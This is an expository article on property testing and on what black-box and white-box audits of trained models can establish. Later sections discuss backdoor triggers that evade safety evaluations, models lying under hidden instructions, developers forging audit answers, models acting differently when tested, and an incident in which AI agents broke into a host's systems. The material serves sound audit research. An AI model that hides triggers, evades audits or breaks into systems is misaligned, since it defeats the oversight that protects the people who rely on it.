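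These binary searches take log₂ n queries each, but better testers use a number of queries that does not depend on n. Bshouty and Haddad cite one that uses on the order of (k log k)/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε. Such testers have to be adaptive, since they also cite a lower bound of order 2^(k/3) for non-adaptive testers when the input distribution is unknown. Under the uniform distribution, non-adaptive testers need only about k^1.5/ε queries.

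Monotonicity has no corrector of this kind, because the value at x does not follow from values at random inputs. Halevy and Kushilevitz proved that every distribution-free tester for monotonicity needs a number of queries exponential in n, whereas the edge tester needs on the order of n/ε under the uniform distribution. Suppose that D is uniform over the members of 2^50 pairs of 100-bit inputs. In each pair, one input x has value 1, and the other input y, obtained from x by changing 25 zeros to ones, has value 0. Every monotone function must be wrong on at least one member of each pair, so f is at distance at least 1/2 from monotone under D. But a tester that receives x cannot tell which 25 bits to flip, and it would need tens of millions of examples from D before it was likely to see both members of a pair.

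### ANDs and threshold functions

Conjunctions, which are ANDs of input bits or their negations, have no useful corrector either. An AND of 50 bits returns 1 on about one input in 10^15, so uniformly random queries reveal almost nothing about its values elsewhere. Under the uniform distribution, conjunctions, decision lists and threshold functions all have testers whose number of queries does not depend on n. *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions* (Glasner and Servedio, 2009) proved that distribution-free testers for all three need at least on the order of (n/log n)^(1/5) queries. Proper learning gives an upper bound on the order of n/ε random examples.

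The proof for conjunctions uses the equation f(a)·f(b) = f(a AND b), where a AND b combines the strings position by position. Every AND of unnegated bits satisfies this equation. The proof uses m random triples a, b, c with c = a AND b, where a and b have the same number of 0s, in different positions.

- In the far version, f returns 1 on a and b and 0 on c. D gives all three strings the same weight. Every AND of unnegated bits is wrong on at least one string in each triple, so f is at distance at least 1/3 from all of them.
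- In the other version, f is a conjunction that returns 0 on a, 1 on b and 0 on c. D gives b twice the weight of c and never supplies a.

In both versions, two thirds of the examples have value 1 and look like b, and one third have value 0 and look like c. To learn more, a tester needs either two examples from the same triple, which takes about √m draws, or a lucky guess at how the 0s of c divide between a and b. Taking m = (n/log n)^(2/5) balances these two routes and gives the bound.

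The bound shows that the number of queries must grow with n, but it is weak for realistic sizes. With the theorem's constant of 1/20, it requires only about six queries for n = 10^12.

Testing is even harder if the tester must tolerate noise as well as an unknown distribution D. The distribution-free linearity test queries inputs that D may never produce. If f is linear on every input that D produces and random elsewhere, its distance from linear under D is 0, but the test will almost certainly reject it. Kopparty and Saraf show that a tolerant tester needs some information about D, and that its useful queries must be distributed roughly like D. They give tolerant testers for several kinds of distribution, including one that makes on the order of 1/γ queries when the input bits are independent and each is 1 with a probability between γ and 1 − γ.

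### Functions that rarely return 1

A standard tester can learn nothing interesting about a function that returns 1 on less than a fraction ε of inputs, because the function is ε-close to "always 0". *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (2025) points out that such functions matter in practice, for example as rules that recognise a rare event. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) introduced relative-error testing, described in the first section, to handle them. The tester needs the random inputs with value 1 that this model supplies, because it might never find one with black-box queries alone.

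The number of queries needed to test monotonicity now depends on N, the number of inputs on which f returns 1, instead of n. Chen, Chen and colleagues report testers for monotonicity and unateness that, for fixed ε, make log N queries up to logarithmic factors. They prove that (log N)^(1−c) queries are necessary for every constant c > 0 when N is at most 2^(αn) for a constant α and ε is small enough. If f returns 1 on a thousand inputs, log₂ N is about 10 for any n. If it returns 1 on 2^(n/2) inputs, log₂ N is n/2, far more than the roughly √n queries that standard testing takes.

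Random inputs on which the function equals 1 are especially useful for testing conjunctions. Every bit that the AND requires is the same in all of them, while any other bit agrees across 20 of them with probability only 2^(−19). *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (2025) shows that juntas also remain testable with relative error. The same is true of ORs of a limited number of ANDs, according to *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026). Threshold functions are harder, but *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) gives a tester whose query count grows more slowly than n.

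### Programs that remember earlier questions

All these testers assume that f is a fixed table. A program that stores earlier queries and its answers can pass every round of the linearity test without computing any fixed function. It answers x and y with coin flips, and when it receives x + y, it returns the sum of its two answers.

For programs of this kind, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proposed running several copies that cannot communicate. In their linearity test, we can send x, y and x + y to three separate copies. Each copy receives one uniformly random input, which gives no information about either of the others, so the copies behave as three fixed functions f, g and h.

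The Fourier proof still works. If a round rejects with probability r, the sum of f̂(S)·ĝ(S)·ĥ(S) over all subsets S is 1 − 2r. By Parseval's equality, the absolute values of the products ĝ(S)·ĥ(S) add up to at most 1, so some coefficient of f has absolute value at least 1 − 2r. This means f is within distance r of a linear function or its negation. The test cannot rule out negations, because copies that return x1 + 1, y1 + 1 and x1 + y1 always pass.

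The tester has to restart the copies before each round, or their answers may depend on earlier rounds. If it can restart the program after every question, one copy is enough, because each answer then depends only on the current question.

### Values that disappear during the test

Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021), in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*, introduced a model in which an adversary who knows f and has seen all the queries so far may erase up to t values of f after each query. A single erasure per query defeats the three-query linearity test, because the adversary can erase f(x + y) as soon as the tester has queried x and y.

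More generally, the adversary can erase every sum of the inputs queried so far. The i-th query creates at most 2^(i−1) − 1 new sums, so an adversary with t = 1,000,000 can erase them all for 20 queries. Until then, the tester sees values only at linearly independent inputs, where it cannot distinguish a random parity from a random function. The number of queries must therefore grow at least like log t.

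A tester can match this growth rate by checking longer sums. It queries 40 random inputs, secretly picks 20 of them, and checks whether their values add up to the value at their sum. There are about 138 billion ways to pick 20, and the adversary can erase only a million values per query, so it almost certainly fails to erase the value at the tester's sum. The Fourier calculation shows that this check rejects a function at distance δ from linear with probability at least 1/2 − (1/2)(1 − 2δ)^19, which is 15.9% for δ = 0.01. If n is at least 100, seven repetitions with fresh inputs take 287 queries and miss a function at distance 0.01 with probability below 1/3.

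The adversary may also corrupt values instead of erasing them. A corrupted value can make a linear function look nonlinear, so the tester can no longer have one-sided error. But in the example, the tester has at most about a 1.5% chance of querying a corrupted value during the whole run, so it still works and wrongly rejects a linear function no more often than that.

Polynomials of higher degree remain testable too. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) reports that the first tester for degree at most 2 used on the order of 1/ε queries for fixed t, but the number of queries grew doubly exponentially with t. A later tester for degree at most d needs on the order of (1/ε)·(log(t/ε))^(3d+3) queries.

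Some simple properties become impossible to test, however many queries the tester makes. One is sortedness, which requires that the numbers in a sequence never decrease from left to right. Two kinds of random sequence show why. Both are made of neighbouring pairs, and each number in the i-th pair is 2i or 2i + 1. In the first kind, a coin flip for each pair decides whether both numbers are 2i or both are 2i + 1, so the sequence is sorted. In the second, each pair contains one of each in random order, so about half the pairs are out of order and the sequence is at distance about 1/4 from sorted. Whenever the tester reads a number, the adversary erases the other number in the pair. Each number the tester reads is then equally likely to be 2i or 2i + 1 in both kinds of sequence, so the tester cannot tell them apart.

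Whether sortedness can be tested despite erasures depends on when the erasures happen. *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing* (2024) notes that a small number of queries is enough if the adversary must erase a constant fraction of the sequence before the test begins.

The edge tester for monotone functions on bit strings has the same weakness. For the function 1 − x_i, each input belongs to exactly one violated edge, so once the tester queries one end, the adversary can erase the value at the other. Comparing inputs that are further apart avoids this problem for this function. With n = 100, an input with fifty 0s, including one at position i, has about two billion violating partners that can be reached by changing ten of its 0s to 1s, so one erasure per query almost never blocks the comparison.

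## What can an audit of a trained model's behaviour establish?

A trained model is a function whose parameters a computer has fitted to examples. It might compute a credit decision from an application or a chatbot's reply from a message. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has black-box access to it. The property being tested is the set of functions for which the audited claim is true, and distance is measured only over the audit's inputs. If the model's replies are partly random, we can treat the random choices as part of the input. A passed audit supports the claim only up to distance ε, and only for inputs like those in the audit.

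### Claims that fit and claims that do not

Suppose a lender claims that its yes-or-no decision does not depend on the applicant's sex, recorded as one bit. As in junta testing, the auditor can test the influence of that bit by flipping it in random applications and comparing the two decisions. If the decision rule is ε-far from ignoring the bit, and both versions of each application count equally, the influence is at least 2ε. For ε = 0.01, the auditor then finds a change with probability at least 2/3 using 55 pairs, or 110 queries, however many other fields the form has.

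The auditor can test the claim that a score never falls as income rises in a similar way. A violation is a pair of applications that differ only in income, where the one with the higher income gets the lower score. The auditor varies one field at a time, so the number of queries needed does not grow with the number of fields. For both claims, the auditor compares the model's answers with each other, so they don't need to know the right score for anyone.

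The claim that a model never behaves harmfully does not fit property testing. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply to x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The claim is then "h is always 0". By the 1/ε bound, ruling out a harmful-reply rate of one in a million with probability 2/3 takes about 1.1 million random inputs, all with harmless replies. A model that answers a billion requests a day could stay below that rate and still give almost a thousand harmful replies daily. People who want a harmful reply also don't choose their inputs at random. The auditor cannot query h directly either, because a person or another program has to judge each reply and may judge it wrongly.

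### Estimating a gap between groups

Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) studies a different fairness claim, demographic parity, by estimating the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in another. The simplest auditor queries random members of each group and subtracts the observed rates. It needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for an error of at most ε. For ε = 0.05, 717 queries per group are enough to succeed with probability 2/3.

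A model can satisfy demographic parity and still depend on the attribute that defines the groups, and it can violate parity without using that attribute. If all inputs are equally likely and one input bit defines the groups, the demographic parity gap equals the Fourier coefficient of that bit, up to sign. The function x1 + x2 modulo 2 then has a gap of 0 between applicants with x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, yet flipping x1 always changes the decision. A rule based only on the applicant's address does not use sex or race, but it can still produce a large gap if the groups live in different places.

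Yan and Zhang reduce the number of queries by assuming that the auditor knows which class the model belongs to. For example, a linear classifier approves an applicant if a weighted sum of numerical features exceeds a threshold. Suppose the features in each group follow a known Gaussian distribution. Once they are rescaled to a standard Gaussian, the group's approval rate depends only on the boundary's distance from the group's centre and on whether the model approves the centre. The auditor uses binary search to find where the boundary crosses each coordinate axis. With two features and crossings 3 and 4 standard deviations from the centre, the boundary is 1/√(1/9 + 1/16) = 2.4 standard deviations away. If the model approves the centre, it approves 99.2% of the group.

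This takes about d queries, up to logarithmic factors, and Yan and Zhang prove that the best possible order for this problem is the smaller of d and 1/ε². For 20 features and ε = 0.01, that means 20 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the reduction depends on the model being linear, which the audit doesn't check. If the model isn't linear, the auditor may learn nothing about its approval rates from its values along the axes, whereas the estimate from random applicants remains valid.

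*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) estimates the gap without first reconstructing the model. It also covers individual fairness, meaning that applicants who differ in only a few fields get the same decision. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) handles several groups at once and judges an audit by how many individual predictions it exposes, since someone can use these to copy the model. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that outside auditors rarely know the distribution of the training data and have to make up their own queries. An approval gap measured on such queries may differ from the gap among real applicants.

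### When the company changes its model after the audit

An accurate estimate may become inaccurate after the audit, because the company can switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every such replacement.

In a simple example, one group has a single profile, which every model in the class rejects. The other group has n equally likely profiles, and the class allows any combination of decisions on them. With n = 1,000,000, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the gap between the groups' acceptance rates to within ε = 1/4 with probability at least 90%. A manipulation-proof estimate, which must stay within 1/4 even if the company later changes its decisions on unqueried profiles, takes half a million queries. If the model rejects every profile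 the auditor queries, the company can later approve all the others, so the gap could be anything from 0 to the unqueried share. A single estimate can be within 1/4 of all those values only if that share is at most 1/2.

Smaller classes leave less room for such changes. The auditor tracks all models in the class that fit the answers so far, and stops once the largest and smallest gaps among them differ by at most 2ε. The midpoint is then within ε of the true gap. Yan and Zhang define the query plan that minimises the worst-case number of queries, but show that even approximating this minimum is computationally hard. They therefore give a faster randomised auditor whose query count is within logarithmic factors of the best plan's, provided that models in the class can be fitted to data quickly.

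### Rare triggers in testing, common triggers in use

The fairness estimates average over many inputs, so a few unusual ones hardly affect them, but safety evaluations often look for those unusual inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers an unsafe model that gives the same answers as a safe one except on a set of inputs called triggers. Triggers make up a fraction ε of the inputs in the evaluation but a larger fraction δ of the inputs in use. For example, snow may be rare in the test data for a self-driving car that a customer drives only in a snowy region. Let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggers and other inputs.

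An evaluator who draws m random inputs from the evaluation sees no trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m. The safe and unsafe models then look identical, although their average harm in use differs by δL. Srivastava concludes that the evaluator's expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = L = 1, this is 0.23 after 100 queries and 0.012 after 3,000. The factor (1 − ε)^m comes from the familiar 1/ε argument, which the paper's separate theorem on query complexity restates. This setting adds the factor δ because ε is how often triggers appear in the evaluation's inputs, while the harm depends on how often they appear in actual use. If the evaluator could draw inputs from actual use, as a distribution-free tester can, then with δ = 1 the first query would be a trigger.

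The bound for adaptive evaluators is much weaker. Srivastava makes each input a trigger with probability ε, so that no query strategy finds one faster than random guessing, and obtains an error of at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). Srivastava acknowledges that triggers chosen this way are just as rare in use as in the evaluation. At ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound is at most 0.00025. An evaluator who knows the safe model's average harm could add εL/2 to it without querying the model and be wrong by only about 0.0005.

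A third theorem uses a trapdoor function f_s with a secret index s. An input has two parts, x and z, and is a trigger if f_s(z) = x. Someone with the trapdoor can find a matching z for every x, so every input in use can be a trigger, while the evaluator is supposed to be unable to find any. The proof has a gap, because a function can be hard to invert and still have predictable values. RSA, for example, maps 1 to 1 under every key, so the input (1, 1) would be a trigger. Adding a secret random n-bit string to f_s(z) repairs this. However, m queries then find a trigger with probability at most m/2^n, however much the evaluator computes, so the cryptographic assumption is not needed to hide the triggers. As before, the obstacle is that the deviation is too rare to find.

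These bounds show what a worst-case model can hide. They do not imply that ordinary training produces models with such triggers, as Srivastava notes.

The preprint also claims that access to a model's internals removes the barrier. Its theorem requires a detector that recognises triggers from the internals, and (18/(γ²r²))·ln(12/η) inputs from both the evaluation and actual use, where γ is the detector's quality, r the permitted error and η the chance of failure. For r = η = 0.05 and a perfect detector, this is about 39,000 inputs from each. With the same r and η, an evaluator could instead query the model on 738 inputs from actual use and average the harm. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that the internals help. Its proof also treats all evaluation inputs as evidence about the harm on triggers, although only a fraction ε are triggers.

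### Judging one input instead of the whole model

An auditor may only need to recognise the trigger when a user submits it, rather than find it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues define this task in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* as a game between an attacker and a defender, for a known class of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and a function f from the class.
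2. The game draws a random trigger from the distribution. The attacker then chooses another function f* from the class that differs from f at the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
3. With probability 1/2 each, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger. It sees a complete description of the function, can draw labelled examples, and has to say whether the input is a trigger.

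The order matters because an attacker who could choose f after seeing the trigger could give f a single exception at the trigger and f* a single exception at some other input. In both cases the defender would see a function with one exception and an unrelated input, and could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which members of the class can produce every possible pattern of values. To see why a larger ε is a problem, suppose f takes random values on d equally weighted inputs where every pattern is possible. Changing f at the trigger alone affects a fraction 1/d of the inputs and leaves the values just as random as before.

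When ε is small enough, the defender can predict what f would have returned. It draws about 1/(5ε) examples, and with probability at least 4/5 none of them is a changed input. It uses these examples to predict f's value at the submitted input, with a method that errs with probability at most about 5dε. It repeats this with fresh examples, takes the majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the model's answer. For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the defender wins at least 98% of the time. It needs only examples and the class, not the model's description.

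The prediction method may take exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from random examples under any distribution, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which gives an efficient defence. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when given the full description of the function.

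Reading the description can still make defence much faster than learning. Suppose the functions are decision trees with 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf at depth k covers a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and one at depth k′ in f*, the two trees differ on all inputs that reach both leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^(−k−k′). If ε is at most 2^(−60), at least one of the two depths must be 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability below one in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f*. The defender only has to follow the submitted input through the tree and raise the alarm if it ends at depth 30 or more.

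Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when the signs of training are missing. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing forces such a model's trigger to be chosen at random. The voting defence relies on that randomness and on learning, the process that would have produced the bad behaviour. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model computes its answer, like the one for decision trees.

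### Reading a few of the weights

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies property testing to the model's parameters. Its basic network has n input bits and one hidden layer of m units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. The network returns 1 if a weighted sum of the units' outputs is positive, and 0 otherwise. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and a query reads one weight.

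A network is (ε, δ)-far from computing a function g if no change to at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer makes it agree with g on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For g = "always 0", a tester needs to read on the order of ln²(1/ε)/ε⁶ weights, regardless of the network's size, for any δ down to e^(−n/16). Deciding exactly whether a network always returns 0 is NP-hard. The tester samples some input bits and hidden units, reads the weights between them, and checks whether this smaller network, with a suitable correction at the output, ever returns 1.

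Reading a network's weights can reveal behaviour that testing on random inputs misses. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that are far from "always 0" in this sense but return 1 so rarely that random sampling needs exponentially many inputs to find one that returns 1. Their tester rejects these networks after reading a constant number of weights.

The tester can also miss a single hidden exception. For example, a network might have all weights 0 except in one hidden unit, which has weight +1 from the first input bit, −1 from all the others, and +1 to the output. This network returns 1 only on the input that is 1 followed by 0s. Setting one weight to 0 removes this behaviour, so the network is close to "always 0" and the tester may accept it. A network can even return 1 on almost every input and be close to "always 0", if its positive outputs are small enough that changing a few weights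 would make them negative. Passing this test shows only that a small repair would make the network behave as claimed, not that it already does.

The notion fails for some properties. Czumaj and Sohler prove that unless ε is very small, every network of this kind is close either to "always 0" or to the OR of all its input bits. With 10,000 input bits and δ = 0.01, this holds for ε above roughly 5% in all but very small networks. Both functions are monotone, so a monotonicity tester can accept every network without reading any weights. It would accept a lender's claim that scores rise with income without checking it, whereas comparing pairs of applications does test the claim.

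Two stronger guarantees also cannot be obtained with a few queries. In the distribution-free model, testing for "always 0" takes at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k, so nearly n. A tester with one-sided error needs on the order of m queries, because a network might still compute "always 0" if the tester has read too few of its weights.

Constant query counts can also be very large. If we ignore the constant factor and set the permitted error to 1/3, the tester reads about 12 million weights at ε = 0.1 and more than 10^13 at ε = 0.01. With ℓ hidden layers, the bound grows as (1/ε)^(8ℓ), which is 10^16 for two layers at ε = 0.1. The theorem shows that the local structure of these networks carries information about their behaviour, but the tester is not practical for auditing a large model.

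### Help from a party the auditor does not trust

A company usually knows more about its model than the auditor does, and it may be willing to answer questions, though not always truthfully. In an interactive proof of proximity, introduced by Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, a prover with plenty of computing power tries to convince a verifier that a function has a property. The verifier reads few of the function's values and exchanges messages with the prover. It must accept if the function has the property and the prover is honest, and it must reject with high probability if the function is ε-far from having the property, whatever the prover says.

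Suppose a lender claims that its model approves exactly half of the applicants on a file of 2^20, or about a million. An auditor who works alone and wants to detect an error of one percentage point needs almost 5,000 random queries. With the lender's help, each round of checking takes one query:

1. The lender states how many applicants the model approves in each half of the file. The auditor checks that the two numbers add up to the claimed total and that neither exceeds the size of its half.
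2. The auditor picks one of the halves at random, and the lender splits its claim for that half in the same way. After 20 steps, they reach a single applicant, for whom the lender has now claimed a decision.
3. The auditor queries the model on this applicant and rejects if the actual decision is different.

Taken together, the statements the lender would make for all possible choices assign a decision to every applicant, with exactly half approved. If the model's true approval rate is at least one percentage point away from half, the assigned and actual decisions differ for at least 1% of applicants, so each round catches the error with probability at least 1%. That makes 110 rounds, with one query each, enough. This reduces the number of queries from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, and an honest lender always passes.

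The auditor's queries must go to the real model. If the lender can choose the answers, it can pass the audit by repeating the decision it has just claimed.

Interactive proofs of proximity exist for a wide range of properties, but the general constructions require a lot of computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which uses them in proof systems meant for overseeing AI, describes the best-known one. Suppose a circuit whose longest chain of gates has length D can check the property on a table of N values. The verifier's running time then includes a term of order 1/ε and one of order εND, up to logarithmic factors. For a file of a million cases and ε = 0.001, these are about 1,000 and 1,000·D. For a function on 100 input bits, their sum is at least about 10^15 whatever the value of ε, and the prover would have to process a table with more than 10^30 entries.

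Yan and Zhang cite 2021 work by Goldwasser and others on using a prover to verify that a model is almost as accurate as the best one in a given class. For some classes, this takes less data than learning the model, and for others it takes just as much.

### Experiments that vary the auditor's access

The theorems compare kinds of access in the worst case, whereas Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compare them on particular models. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit, and vary its access to the audited model, the number of queries it gets and the number of parameters it has. Access ranges from the model's outputs alone, to the numerical scores behind them, to the values in its hidden layers.

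In one task, the probe estimates the demographic parity gap of small classifiers with five input features. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 such classifiers, used 1,155 of them to train the probes, and gave each probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, while fuller access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, since the gap depends only on outputs and the main difficulty is estimating two averages.

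Another task is to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The probes learn from replies to true-or-false questions, where hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The measure is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 replies but no hidden layers, the probes reached 0.90 on average. With only the hidden layer nearest the output, they reached 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average.

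Much of this advantage disappeared when the type of lie changed. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the type used in training to 0.67 on new types, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. For one new type, two of the models scored close to 0.5, and extra access made the probes slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers may partly reveal the instruction to deceive, and that probes with more access fit the training situation more closely. A high score in such an audit therefore supports claims about the types of lie tested much more than claims about other types.

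A probe's score is only a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same access, because another method might do better. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, so the scores are somewhat higher than a typical run's. The probes also learn from many examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have.

Other evidence for fuller access is thin. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. One failure does not show that queries could never have been enough. In practice, auditors may get even less than full query access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days, covered seven agreed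 questions, and could not query the main model involved.

### When the answers do not come from the model in use

In Goyal and colleagues' remaining task, the developer tampers with the answers to an audit. They trained 1,500 small classifiers. For half of the probe's examples, the developer reports the model's response to a different input, the closest one to the real query that gets the opposite decision with similar confidence. The probe has to tell these responses from honest ones on classifiers it has not seen before.

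Given only the decisions, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A reported decision is a single bit, and either value could be the honest answer of some classifier. The black-box model assumes that the answers come from the function under test, so it offers no way to check that they do. On average, adding the numerical output behind the decision raised the probe's score by 0.08, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by another 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. These gains relied on the probe receiving the true internal values for the substituted input. A developer who forged those values too would be harder to catch, though it would be difficult to forge them consistently.

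A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Srivastava mentions this possibility, as do Goyal and colleagues, but neither paper measures how often it happens. The effect on an audit depends on what reveals the test. If the model reacts to the wording of the questions, it is still a fixed function, but the audit's inputs differ from those in use, so drawing the questions from real requests would help. If the company's system recognises the auditor's account, or the model remembers earlier questions, the auditor no longer has a fixed function to test. The auditor must then start a new session for each request, just as a program with a memory is restarted after every question, and send the requests through ordinary accounts.
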